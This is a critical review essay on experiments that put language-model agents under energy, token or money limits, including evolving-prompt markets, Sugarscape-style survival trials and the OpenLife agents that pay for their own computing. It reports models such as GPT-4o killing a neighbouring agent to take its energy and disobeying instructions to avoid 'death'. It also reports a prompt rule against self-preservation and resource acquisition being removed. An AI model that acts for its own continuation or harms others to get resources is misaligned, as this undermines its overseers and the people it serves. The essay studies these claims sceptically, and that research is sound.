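Selection can make language models use fewer tokens in much the same way. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as subtracting one product of two five-digit numbers from another. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each problem. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one condition, the only charge was 500 units for a wrong answer; in another, it was one unit for each token the agent wrote.

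An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the researchers replaced it. To make the replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable surviving agents and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation". They never told the agents, or the model rewriting the prompts, how the market worked. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback on their answers.

With fines for wrong answers, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 94 per cent in the last, and average token use rose from 312 to 443. With a charge for tokens, an agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts included phrases such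 as "You are a silent calculator". Wrong answers were not rewarded, but the agents had to write out a long multiplication to get it right, and they were charged for the tokens.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without payments or bankruptcy, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, and token use from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant over ten runs, but both suggest that Sonnet 4.6 tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Selection may therefore not explain the whole rise to 94 per cent. The comparison supports an effect of selection on accuracy in both markets and on token use in the market that charged for it, but it doesn't establish that selection caused the extra token use in the market that fined mistakes.

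Charging for tokens therefore led agents to use them sparingly, although no agent had any information about a charge. In eight of the ten runs with that charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. All the agents shared the same unchanging weights, so bankruptcy removed only a paragraph of instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues have published the evolved prompts, so anyone could run a bankrupt agent's prompt again.

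### The Energy Society

The agents in the next simulation did know what their tokens cost. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small open models share a world for up to 30 rounds, called days. Three of them have a nominal size of 4 billion weights, one of 8 billion and one of 9 billion. Each has a store of energy, and every call to a model costs it

C = k·T·S^α

where T is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of weights. In the main experiment, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5, so S^α is the square root of the size. If a model of size 4 writes 4,000 tokens, the cost is 0.015 × 4,000 × 2 = 120 units. The same text costs a model of size 9 180 units, because the square root of 9 is 3.

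In the Energy Society, agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice exam questions, with 12 available each day. A correct answer earns 200 units for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. A wrong answer earns nothing. Every day, each active agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself, then decides whether to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. An agent that does nothing still loses 10 units plus the tokens it used to decide, so the simulation has a form of upkeep, unlike an ordinary token balance. An agent that reaches zero stops acting until another agent's donation revives it.

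Hansen and colleagues prompted the agents to treat staying active as their primary motivation. They also told each agent to maximize its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative version. They ran each version five times. The table gives the average number of days each model was active. It also gives each model's approximate token use in the competitive version, calculated by dividing the energy it spent by its price per token.

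| Model | Size | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Tokens per day, with size penalty | Tokens per day, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

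In the competitive version, the three small models stayed active to the end of every run, while both large ones always ran out. The large models used more units per token and also wrote more. Qwen3.5-9B used about 451 units a day and earned back only 38 per cent of them.

The last column comes from a variant in which Hansen and colleagues set α to 0. This makes S^α equal to 1 for every model, so each model uses 60 units for 4,000 tokens, whatever its size. No agent ran out in this variant. Large models no longer used more units than small ones, but small models also used half as many as before, so it was easier for every agent to avoid running out.

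Token counts hardly differ between the two variants. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens a day when each token used 0.015 units, and about the same number when each used three times as much and the model was going to run out within a week. Its prompt stated the rate. Many animals move less or lower their body temperature when food is short, but the models apparently didn't reduce their writing at all. Some adjustment could have gone undetected, because each variant had five runs and the averages cover only the days when a model was active.

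The agents' goal affected whether they donated energy. They never did so in the competitive version, but in the cooperative version Gemma4-E4B used 29 per cent of its turns to donate, and the two large models received 59 donations between them over the five runs. The donations kept the large models going for longer, but Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy at least once in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. No model in the cooperative version earned as much energy as it spent. In the variant without the size penalty, no agent ran out or donated, so the agents seem to have used donations mainly to revive one another.

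Each agent faced the same threat in both versions, but changing one sentence of the prompt made some agents give away the energy that kept them active. This shows that the instruction influenced how the agents treated their energy more than the shortage did. It doesn't show that the agents lacked a need, since people also sometimes starve themselves for a cause.

In a variant where agents made no recommendations to one another, they wrote less, and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 15.6 days in the competitive version instead of 5.2. With half as many questions, the small models still reached day 30 in the competitive version, but Gemma4-E4B ran out at least once in three of the five cooperative runs. When agents could pay 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all.

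Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" as an analogy and don't mean that the agents are living organisms. They also warn that the metaphor could encourage people to anthropomorphize AI systems. Their caution is justified, because a donation completely reverses the effect of running out.

### An energy level that a model can read

Li's *Metabolic Self-Organization* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that vulnerability can give rise to agency. This is close to the "artificial hunger" that *AGI Needs Hunger* proposes. Li connected a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to a simulated energy store that drains as the model generates tokens. The drain depends on an estimate of variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly a system's expectations fit its input. The model could also receive its energy level as input, which Li compares to an animal's sense of its internal state.

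With this feedback, the model lasted more than 31 steps, compared with about 20 without it. When Li removed the feedback, the model collapsed within 13 steps. Li also disturbed the model with random noise. It lasted 20.5 steps on average when successive disturbances were similar, but only 8.6 when they were unrelated. Li interprets the seven experiments as showing that a functional boundary between the model and its surroundings emerged spontaneously.

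The gain from 20 to 31 steps is good evidence that the model used the reading, but not that vulnerability produced the improvement. The model was equally vulnerable without the reading, because in both cases its energy drained and its run ended when none was left.

A better test of vulnerability would give two copies of a model the same falling number and stop only one of them when the number reaches zero. As long as the weights stay fixed, copies with the same context have the same output probabilities, so any difference in their behaviour before the cut-off would be due to chance. A future cut-off can affect a model's behaviour only if something about it is already in the text or has shaped the weights.

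A bacterium can't respond to a future death either, but a shortage of sugar soon changes the machinery that produces its behaviour. In Li's model, the shortage doesn't affect the machinery and appears only as a number in the model's input. It would also be useful to know how the model did with a meaningless number in the same place, since in Nabi and colleagues' coding experiment an irrelevant sentence worked as well as a true statement of the budget.

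Another of Li's results counts against the comparison with hunger. The free-energy measure rose and fell with the energy level, with a slope of 0.0043 without feedback but only 0.0004 with it. Li describes the result with feedback as constant frugality. In Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated protocell, need is zero when the cell is thriving and grows steeply as its reserves fall. Being about equally frugal with a full store and a nearly empty one is sensible, but it means the model's frugality doesn't depend on how badly it needs energy.

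### Agents that attacked one another for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, control of agents in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. The simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents that gather resources on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. It gains 50 units by stepping on a food source and uses 150 to copy itself. Agents can also share energy, send messages, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero.

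In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could roughly double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and both Gemini models in 50 per cent. Before one attack, an agent sent its neighbour a message that began with an apology. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

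In another experiment, the researchers instructed agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the path crossed a poison zone, and the researchers warned in the prompt that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

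Masumori and Ikegami describe these results as the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents. In the poison experiment, turning back might instead reflect a judgement about the task, because an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure. The percentages and their reported spread also imply only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five out of six.

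They also repeated the trials after adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 per cent (five of six trials) to 16.7 per cent (one of six). A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

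Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks under the original prompt may reflect a real survival instinct, since they largely stopped when an extra sentence described the situation as a game. But that sentence didn't change the energy rules or what happened when an agent's energy reached zero. Telling a hungry animal that it is in a game wouldn't reduce its need for food. People may well fight less seriously over food in a game than in a famine, so an agent that responds to the description could still have needs. But the attack rate is a poor measure of need, since it can change while the supposed need stays the same.

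### Prompts, training text and the fear of death

Masumori and Ikegami avoided telling their agents to survive, but the prompt still contained many cues. It stated that an agent without energy would "die", offered killing and reproduction as possible actions, listed the agent's descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers found that "attack" and "attack and eliminate" led to similar behaviour to "attack and kill". This rules out that one choice of words as the cause, but not the references to death, descendants and feelings. Hansen and colleagues made staying active an explicit goal.

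Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and about beings that die and mostly don't want to. Novels, war memoirs, wildlife documentaries and survival manuals describe what people and animals do when food runs short. A model trained on such text can be expected to continue a prompt about dwindling energy with plans to get more. Much of the training text also concerns robots and computers that resist being switched off, so changing the character from an animal to a machine doesn't avoid the problem.

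Masumori and Ikegami themselves offer much the same explanation, suggesting that survival-oriented reasoning permeates human writing and that models absorb it as part of rational behaviour. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that the model has a need. A well-fed novelist can write convincingly about a starving man by drawing on knowledge of hunger. The model may likewise have learned a great deal about what dying creatures do without being in their situation.

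Someone who thinks the models have survival instincts could reply that a drive is real whatever its origin. Evolution gave animals theirs, and training might have given language models something that works the same way. This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether the models have a stable tendency to preserve themselves. The evidence for that is weak, because the behaviour varied so much between models and with one sentence of the prompt, but later models or better experiments could provide stronger evidence.

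Even a stable tendency wouldn't establish a need. A sick animal that has lost its appetite still needs food and will starve without it. A programmer could write a program that displays a plea not to close its window, although closing the window would do the program no harm. To find out whether something needs a supply, an observer has to see what happens to it when the supply fails. Its efforts to avoid that outcome are separate evidence about how it behaves. *The Embodied Hijack*, which concerns the human tendency to attribute agency to machines, makes a similar distinction between systems that give signals of agency and systems whose organization grounds those signals.

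The experiments are more informative about behaviour. Researchers can use them to find out which wordings make an agent hoard, share or abandon its task, and Pilgrim and colleagues' market shows that charging for one thing can ruin another. These results matter to operators whether or not the agent needs anything, since an agent that gives up its task because its prompt mentions death is unreliable. Experiments could also separate the effect of the words from the effect of the limit by independently varying what agents are told and what happens when they run out.

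### Damage that lasts and damage that resets

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) largely avoids the problem of training text, because no language model chooses what its agent does. The Embodied Mortal Agent uses a language encoder to represent the style of incoming requests, but a statistical planner picks one of four actions and the program then prints a fixed text. The designers openly gave the agent a single goal, to prolong its expected life.

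The agent has a simulated body that starts with 350 units of health, never heals and dies at zero. In each encounter, a simulated partner asks it a question. The agent can refuse silently and lose no health, or refuse and appeal for protection, losing 0.25 units. It can also answer and either appeal for protection or propose an exchange of favours, losing 1.75 units. Four rounds of ageing follow every encounter, and the agent loses about 1 unit in each unless the partner decides to protect it. It loses more health from the same damage as its health declines, up to about twice as much near death. At full health, the agent therefore loses less on average by answering than by staying silent and unprotected if answering gives it more than about a 44 per cent chance of protection.

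Over 60 encounters, the agent learns what to expect from its partners. In some simulated societies, partners who ask politely tend to protect an agent that appeals to them, while those who ask in a businesslike way respond better to an offer of exchange. In others the pattern is reversed. By the end, agents from the two kinds of society have learned opposite ways of dealing with the same requests.

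Chen and Chen then took 400 of these adult agents and continued each life under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. Under the second, the agent suffered the same damage in each encounter, but the program restored its health before the next. Under the third, its health never changed. The right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points under all three. That protection left the agent better off in the next encounter only when damage lasted.

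The researchers also compared agents that used everything they had learned about styles and partners with agents that lumped all their experience together. When damage lasted, the better-informed agents survived about one turn longer over the next 40 turns. When damage was reset or absent, their knowledge raised their score on an external measure of social success but did not affect their future health.

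Some of this follows from the design. If a program restores an agent's health after each encounter, nothing the agent does can affect its health in the next. Chen and Chen also gave the agents in the two control conditions a different goal, the external score, so those agents had no reason to take health into account. The difference in behaviour that they attribute to lasting damage was also small. Moving an agent from good health to near death shifted its choice of action by about 1.6 percentage points more when damage lasted than under the other rules.

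The comparison is still useful because it isolates a feature of bodily need that many digital limits lack. What an animal does today changes the body it has to act with tomorrow. A software agent that gets a fresh token allowance for each task resembles the simulated agent whose health resets, since using too many tokens on one task doesn't affect the next. An agent that draws on a single balance for months is closer to the simulated agent whose damage lasts.

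Chen and Chen count their agent as precarious, along with six earlier systems, including the agents in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation. Their definition is looser than Di Paolo's because it doesn't require an agent to produce itself, only to regulate conditions that can get worse and that affect what it can go on to do. They acknowledge that their agent lacks self-production, organizational closure and norms that arise from a system's own organization, and that these would be a stronger achievement. A programmer chose the agent's 350 units of health and wrote the rule that reduces them.

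Chen and Chen saved each adult agent and started all three continuations from the same file, so an agent that died in one continuation could still be used in another. They propose to attach a later version to a physical body, where some damage would be irreversible and repairs would require resources. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) takes language-model agents out of simulation in a different way and reports their first income from the outside world.

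## Agents that must pay for their own computing

An agent whose account can receive money may be able to earn what its computing costs, while an agent with a fixed allowance can only make it last longer. Cryptocurrency makes such an account easy to set up, because whoever has a wallet's secret key can move the money in it, whereas a bank normally requires a customer with a legal identity. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reported that agents could receive, transfer and spend funds on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. The harness gives the model a payment tool, which the agent can use to buy inference, storage or server time.

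Some developers program agents to stop when their money runs out. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency news site Bankless described one example, Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway. Automaton monitors its wallet while it works, spends less when the balance is low, and stops at zero. The agents in the Energy Society faced a similar rule, but Automaton's balance is money that a provider will accept.

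### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition that an agent must meet to fund itself. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries

An agent that pays for its own computing spends money on inference (tokens), tools (paid services such as web search), hosting (the server and storage), transactions (fees for moving cryptocurrency), and retries (money wasted on failed attempts). Only hosting normally costs money while the agent is idle, because providers charge for a rented server whether or not it is in use.

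Suppose an agent spends $15 a day: $9 on inference, $2 on tools, $2 on hosting, 50 cents on transactions and $1.50 on retries. If it has a one in ten chance each day of landing a $200 job, its expected revenue is $20 a day, which is more than its costs. But if it starts with $150, it can pay for only ten days without a job, and the chance of ten straight days without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An agent that should make a profit on average can therefore go bankrupt first, just as an animal can starve in a place that has enough food over the year.

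Income can also arrive too late. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where language models run simulated shops, revenue is held in escrow for nine days, with a further wait for withdrawal. Two runs with GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their revenue had cleared. Bankruptcy required ten overdrawn mornings in a row, which 80 of the 90 runs avoided. The shops' bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the shop's wallet already had enough money to cover the shortfall, but the agent hadn't transferred it. In a fasting animal, falling blood sugar changes hormone levels, which releases stored fat without the animal having to notice that it needs it.

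Qu and colleagues add that an agent can fund itself and still depend on one host, so shutting down the host disables the agent whatever its balance. A well-fed animal can also be killed, but it carries its reserves in its body, where its own cells use them. An agent can spend its money only while somebody's machine is running its program.

### Six agents and 600 dollars

OpenLife put language-model agents under this kind of pressure with real money and real customers. Masumori describes six agents that ran over about twelve weeks, starting in late March 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used a copy of Gemma 4 on a local machine. They had long-term memory, internet access and a chat server shared with the researchers, but no assigned task. Each agent started with a budget of $600. Every call to a model reduced that budget, and running out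 counted as death.

The harness had a "heartbeat" that woke an agent at regular intervals, at first every five minutes. Each waking started a new run, in which the model had to read its files to find out what it had been doing. *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), an account of the experiment by its first agent, sami, reports more than 40 wakings that cost $0.85 of a $1 daily budget. Each time, the model read its notes, found nothing to do, wrote that it was going back to sleep, and stopped. At about 2 cents a waking, or 25 cents an hour, these idle wakings alone would have used up a day's budget in about four hours.

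On the third morning, a researcher lengthened the interval to 24 hours and let the agent set its own alarms. The agent then rewrote SOUL.md, the file the model reads at the start of each run to learn who it is. The default text described an excellent assistant. The new text contained a greeting to the next run, "good morning. Start reading here."

Masumori takes the rewriting as evidence that a crisis in the conditions an agent needs to persist can reorganize how it describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity. The timing fits, but sami openlife mentions that on the same day the agent's creator told it that it had 30 days to start earning its own living or die, and also asked whether it wanted a name of its own. Either event could have prompted a language model to write a new description of itself, even if waking had cost nothing.

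*Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that the agent published 32 articles, built three small products and earned nothing in its first week. It had $499 left. At that rate of spending, $600 would last about six weeks. The other agents did no better, and none earned enough to keep going before its balance ran out. On 9 May, six weeks after sami's first run, the researchers began providing an allowance of $15 a day.

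The allowance also changed what happens when the agent runs out of money. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, samiopenlife explains that if it overspends, it stops until the budget resets at 7 a.m. Tokyo time. This is closer to a rate limit than to death, because an agent that overspends on Monday loses the rest of that day but is no worse off on Tuesday.

In June, sami compiled some of its writing into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. Six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori describes this as the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task the researchers had assigned. The $5 would pay for eight hours of the allowance, so sami would have had to sell three copies a day to cover all of it, not counting any fees.

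The agent's blog gives different figures. It counts $50 from an early contract to build a bot, which Masumori may have left out because somebody assigned the job. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* also puts the daily budget at $30, twice the amount in the earlier post. Masumori's figures are safer to use, but by either account the agent earned at most a few per cent of its costs.

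### Why the agents earned so little

Masumori gives an internal and an external reason. The internal one is that models are competent at solving problems they are given but much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. The external one is that websites are built for people. They require phone numbers and proof that the user is human, and they often exclude software that acts for itself. GitHub banned sami's account within a week, and two publishing platforms later banned or suspended sami too.

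Demand for agent services is also low so far. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* (2026) covers 96,056 services with measured use. Calls to these services over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, an average of 78 cents per service. Actual receipts may be lower.

Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a funding request, describes an individual's experiment with a similar result. An agent told to pay for itself made $1.11 in a month, while its server cost about $10 a day. It entered 50 competitions for small paid jobs, had no submission rejected and came first twice, but it never sold anything directly to a customer. The quality of its work seems not to have been the main obstacle.

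Even an agent with an existing business can struggle. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent given 24 hours to expand a company that had one iPhone app. The agent brought in no new revenue and lost $447, without paying for the 320.7 million tokens it read. At the Opus 5 prices given earlier, reading those tokens would cost about $160 if all came from storage and $1,600 if none did, so the loss including computing was probably much larger.

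These results cover particular models and a very young market. Models have improved quickly, and one that can keep a simulated shop solvent for a year may well be able to earn $15 a day. An argument that money differs from food should therefore not depend on agents continuing to fail.

### Changes during the experiment

OpenLife's agents became much more active on their own initiative, but the cause is hard to identify because the researchers kept changing the system. The most important change was to the system prompt. The default text came from OpenClaw, the open-source platform they used to build OpenLife. It described the agent as a personal assistant and instructed it not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, the researchers removed this passage and described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed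 the labels in its transcripts from Assistant and User to Self and Other.

The number of unprompted messages from agents rose steeply afterwards. Masumori accepts that the new wording plausibly caused much of the increase. The date of the change is uncertain for at least one agent, since sami openlife says it and a collaborator removed the same passage on its fifth day.

Throughout, people opened accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents requested. When GitHub banned sami, one collaborator set up a replacement server within hours and another gave the agent its own machine. Much of the agents' apparent persistence was therefore partly due to human help.

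The agents could also find out what the experiment was about. The researchers left its aims out of the prompts but didn't hide them, and several agents discussed the research and proposed changes to it. Their writing about survival may therefore repeat ideas from the project as well as from the models' training text. The agent sami also needed readers, which gave it a commercial reason to write about dying whether or not anything about its situation resembled death. By its own account, its news summaries got at most three reactions or views each, so somebody advised it to write about itself. Its article "I Die Every 30 Minutes" then got more than 200 views.

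OpenLife had no comparison group. A useful one would have the same models, prompts, tools and human help, but its agents would keep running regardless of what they spent or earned. If those agents also saved money, changed strategy and wrote books, the budget would not explain the behaviour. Masumori calls OpenLife a proof of concept and argues that researchers can only study how a system adapts its surroundings if it is free to change. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the causes easier to separate.

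Masumori claims that researchers can now build agents that have to earn their persistence and observe them in the real world. Masumori does not claim to have created artificial life or full autonomy, and explicitly disclaims operational closure and autopoiesis. Masumori also says that the budget makes persistence normative, meaning that what an agent does can be good or bad for its own continuation. This is harder to accept for the period after 9 May, because the allowance was already keeping sami running when it sold its book, and it would have kept running without the sale.

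### Earlier systems that earned money

Simpler systems had already earned money and spent it on their own activity. *Gaka-chu* (2022) describes a painting robot with an Ethereum wallet. Over six months in 2021, it sold four canvases at online auctions, repaid the investors who had funded it, and bought more art supplies.

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes something similar without a robot. A smart contract is a program that a blockchain stores and runs. This one sold digital images of branching, tree-like figures for Ether, Ethereum's currency, and used the proceeds to make slightly altered copies of itself. A contract can't start a transaction, so it paid outsiders more than it cost them to trigger it. In 2022 there were 225 of these contracts on Rinkeby, a test network. Ethereum's developers retired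 Rinkeby the following year, after which the contracts' balances could no longer keep them running.

These contracts had no upkeep. A contract without Ether couldn't act, but the network charged nothing to go on storing it.

### A fee for every cycle

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tries to build a cost of living into the rules of a blockchain. The agent is a tiny neural network whose 416 weights a formula derives from its secret key. It runs on devnet, Solana's public test blockchain, where the currency has no value.

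In each cycle, an ordinary computer calculates the network's next state and a cryptographic proof that the registered weights produced it. A program on the blockchain checks the proof, the agent's signature and the balance in an account linked to the agent's key. If all three pass, it records the new state and takes a fee of 10,000 lamports (a lamport is a billionth of one SOL, Solana's currency). If the balance is at or below a floor of 10 million lamports, it rejects the step and the agent's state does not change.

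The account started with 12 million lamports, so it could pay for

(12,000,000 − 10,000,000) / 10,000 = 200 cycles

Suzuki ran one agent for 24 cycles and another for 168. The second ended with 10.32 million lamports, enough for 32 more cycles. The starting balance and the fee determined that remainder, and nothing the agent did could have changed it. Suzuki also drained a spare agent's account below the floor and confirmed that the program rejected its next step. The records don't show how long the 168 cycles took. A separate run of 166 cycles lasted 2.36 days, but it had no fee.

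Suzuki calls the fee metabolic and the check an aliveness predicate, but qualifies both terms. The agent has no income, and Suzuki writes that an agent that also earns enough to support itself is "not yet realised". The operator provides the starting balance and the computer that produces the proofs, and pays the network's ordinary transaction fees. Suzuki also accepts that a stopping rule imposed from outside doesn't give an agent its own norms. To have them, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose viability sets those norms.

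The fee also differs from metabolism in that the agent gets nothing for it. The program sends the money to an address from which nobody can recover it. A cell loses some of its energy as heat, but it uses the rest to repair membranes and make new enzymes. Another difference is that Suzuki's agent would compute the same states if the fee were zero.

The agent also pays only when it takes a step. If the operator switches off the computer for a year, the balance stays the same. Like the cost of a step in Banu's metabolic coalgebra, the fee sets a maximum number of steps. Charging for the time since the previous step would make the fee more like upkeep. This looks feasible, since the program already records when it last checked the balance.

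Rejection isn't final either, because anyone can send more money to the account. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) remark that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, and that a payment from anyone would revive it, even decades later.

### What the money buys

In OpenLife, unlike under a plain token budget, an agent spends money even when it does nothing. On its fourth day, sami calculated that each time it woke up cost $0.73 and that waking 14 times had used $10.22, about half of that day's budget. At that rate, the $499 it had left after a week would have run out in 49 days even if it had done no work.

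This gives an agent a reason to act early. The book took six days to find a buyer, and six days of wakings at $10.22 a day would cost about $61. An agent with only $50 left could therefore publish a book that was going to sell well and still stop before the first payment arrived. The idle cell with 100 units of energy similarly had to set off for food while it still had enough energy for the journey.

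But most of OpenLife's upkeep came from the heartbeat setting, which determined how often the agents woke. The researchers cut upkeep sharply by lengthening the interval from five minutes to 24 hours, and the agents could later change it themselves. Hibernating animals also reduce their upkeep, but they still burn fat and die if it runs out before spring. An agent that cancelled all its alarms would spend nothing on inference, and its files would be unchanged when somebody next woke it.

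Each time the agent woke, the model's context from the previous run was gone, and the agent spent money to reconstruct it from its notes. This is the part of OpenLife that most resembles a body replacing its components, and Masumori describes the rewriting of the identity files as a limited self-reconstructive loop. But the context had disappeared because the harness ended the run, not because it had decayed for lack of maintenance. The notes survived without any spending by the agent, and waking once after a month would have restored as much as waking thousands of times during it.

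Hosting is a better candidate for genuine upkeep. Cloud providers commonly delete the data of customers who stop paying, so an agent that keeps its memory on a rented disk could lose that memory permanently if it ran out of money, rather than just stop running. The loss still depends on the provider choosing to delete files that the disk would have kept for years, and on nobody having made a copy.

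If sami sold three books a day, its writing would pay for the tokens it needed to write more. The answer to one of the five questions, whether a system's own activity can renew its supply, would then be yes. Nothing in principle prevents this. Gaka-chu managed it on a small scale, and the first OpenLife sale shows that the payment route works.

The resemblance to metabolism is much weaker in how the system uses its supply. An organism uses food to make and repair its own parts. When sami pays for inference, it buys the use of Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained before sami existed and runs for many other customers. The model's weights would stay the same if sami stopped paying.

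Depending on others for a supply doesn't rule out a metabolism. Animals can't make their own food from sunlight, and defenders of the comparison can point out that people buy food that others have grown and pay doctors to repair them. The agent differs from an animal in what it does with its supply. An animal turns food into muscle, blood and bone, while the agent spends its money on producing text, which has no effect on how well the machinery that produces it is maintained.

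A provider spends some of its revenue on replacing chips, so sami's payments indirectly helped to maintain the hardware it ran on, but the provider would have replaced the chips without these six small customers. An agent could also pay to train its model further. Changing the weights would be closer to building a part, but the new weights would not wear out if the agent then ran short of money.

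In a stricter design, an agent would run its own copy of a model on its own machine and use its earnings to replace failed parts. If it earned too little, its hardware would gradually break down and it would lose the ability to earn. None of these systems works like that. One OpenLife agent used a model on a local machine, but the researchers provided the machine. Gaka-chu had a body that could wear out, but it spent its earnings on art supplies.

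## Whether the limits belong to the agent or to its operator

OpenLife's researchers chose how much money their agents started with, and when that ran out they chose to hand out $15 a day instead. It is natural to conclude that the limit was theirs and not the agents'. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An operator picks the limit and can change it at will.
2. The operator picks it for the operator's own reasons, such as keeping a bill down.
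3. When the agent reaches the limit, the operator's task suffers and the agent does not.

If these claims are true, a token limit is a rule about the agent, like a speed limit for a van, not a need the agent has.

The first premise is true of a token cap. Sonthalia and colleagues turned theirs off for 21 runs, and the shortage disappeared. It is less true of other limits. An operator can't extend a context window beyond what the developers built the model to handle, or set the price a provider charges per million tokens. The provider can't charge any price it likes either, because it has to pay for chips and electricity. An agent's cash balance therefore reflects a real scarcity, even if the operator chose the starting amount.

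The second premise is usually true but proves little, because a limit can begin with someone else's reasons and still become a need of the creature that has it. For example, breeders developed hens that lay about 300 eggs a year because people wanted eggs. Each shell contains roughly two grams of calcium, and a hen that gets too little in its food draws the rest from its bones. The hen needs so much calcium because of what breeders wanted, but a shortage weakens the hen's own bones.

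The argument therefore depends on the third premise. Before testing that premise, it helps to look at creatures that certainly have needs but don't control their own supply.

### Food that somebody else controls

Organisms don't control their food supply either. A drought can halve the grass on a plain, but hunger is still internal to the zebras that graze there. Outside control of a supply therefore doesn't by itself make a limit external.

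Enactivists answer that where a resource comes from is a separate question from what makes it a need. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that regenerates the constraints that make it up while remaining open to matter from outside. Getting food from outside therefore doesn't make an organism less autonomous. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, an organism needs food because it produces itself. Thompson's bacterium, for example, needs sugar regardless of who puts it in the water.

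A prisoner might use 2,000 kilocalories a day and receive 1,200. The prison governor sets the ration, can change it tomorrow, and may have set it to save money, so the first two premises are as true of the prisoner as of a software agent. But the missing 800 kilocalories come from the prisoner's body, even if the governor declares that 1,200 is a full ration. A kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kilocalories, so the prisoner loses roughly a kilogram every ten days, although the loss slows as the body adapts.

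If an operator cuts an agent's allowance from 2 million tokens a day to 1.2 million, the agent does less work or does it less thoroughly. It does not make up the other 800,000 tokens from its own parts, as a prisoner on reduced rations makes up for missing food by breaking down body tissue. Removing the prisoner's ration would leave him without food, whereas removing the agent's cap would give it access to the supply that the cap was holding back. A prepaid balance is more like the ration, since an agent without one gets no tokens, but it still leaves no deficit for the agent's own parts to cover.

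A pet has even less control than the prisoner. A house cat may never catch anything, and its owner chooses what it eats, when and how much, but those choices don't change what the cat needs. Cats make very little taurine, a compound that their hearts and eyes depend on. In the 1980s vets discovered that some commercial cat foods didn't provide enough, and cats were developing heart disease on what their owners believed was a complete diet. The example also shows that an agent's inability to earn its own tokens is a poor reason to deny that it needs them, because a creature can need food it can't get for itself.

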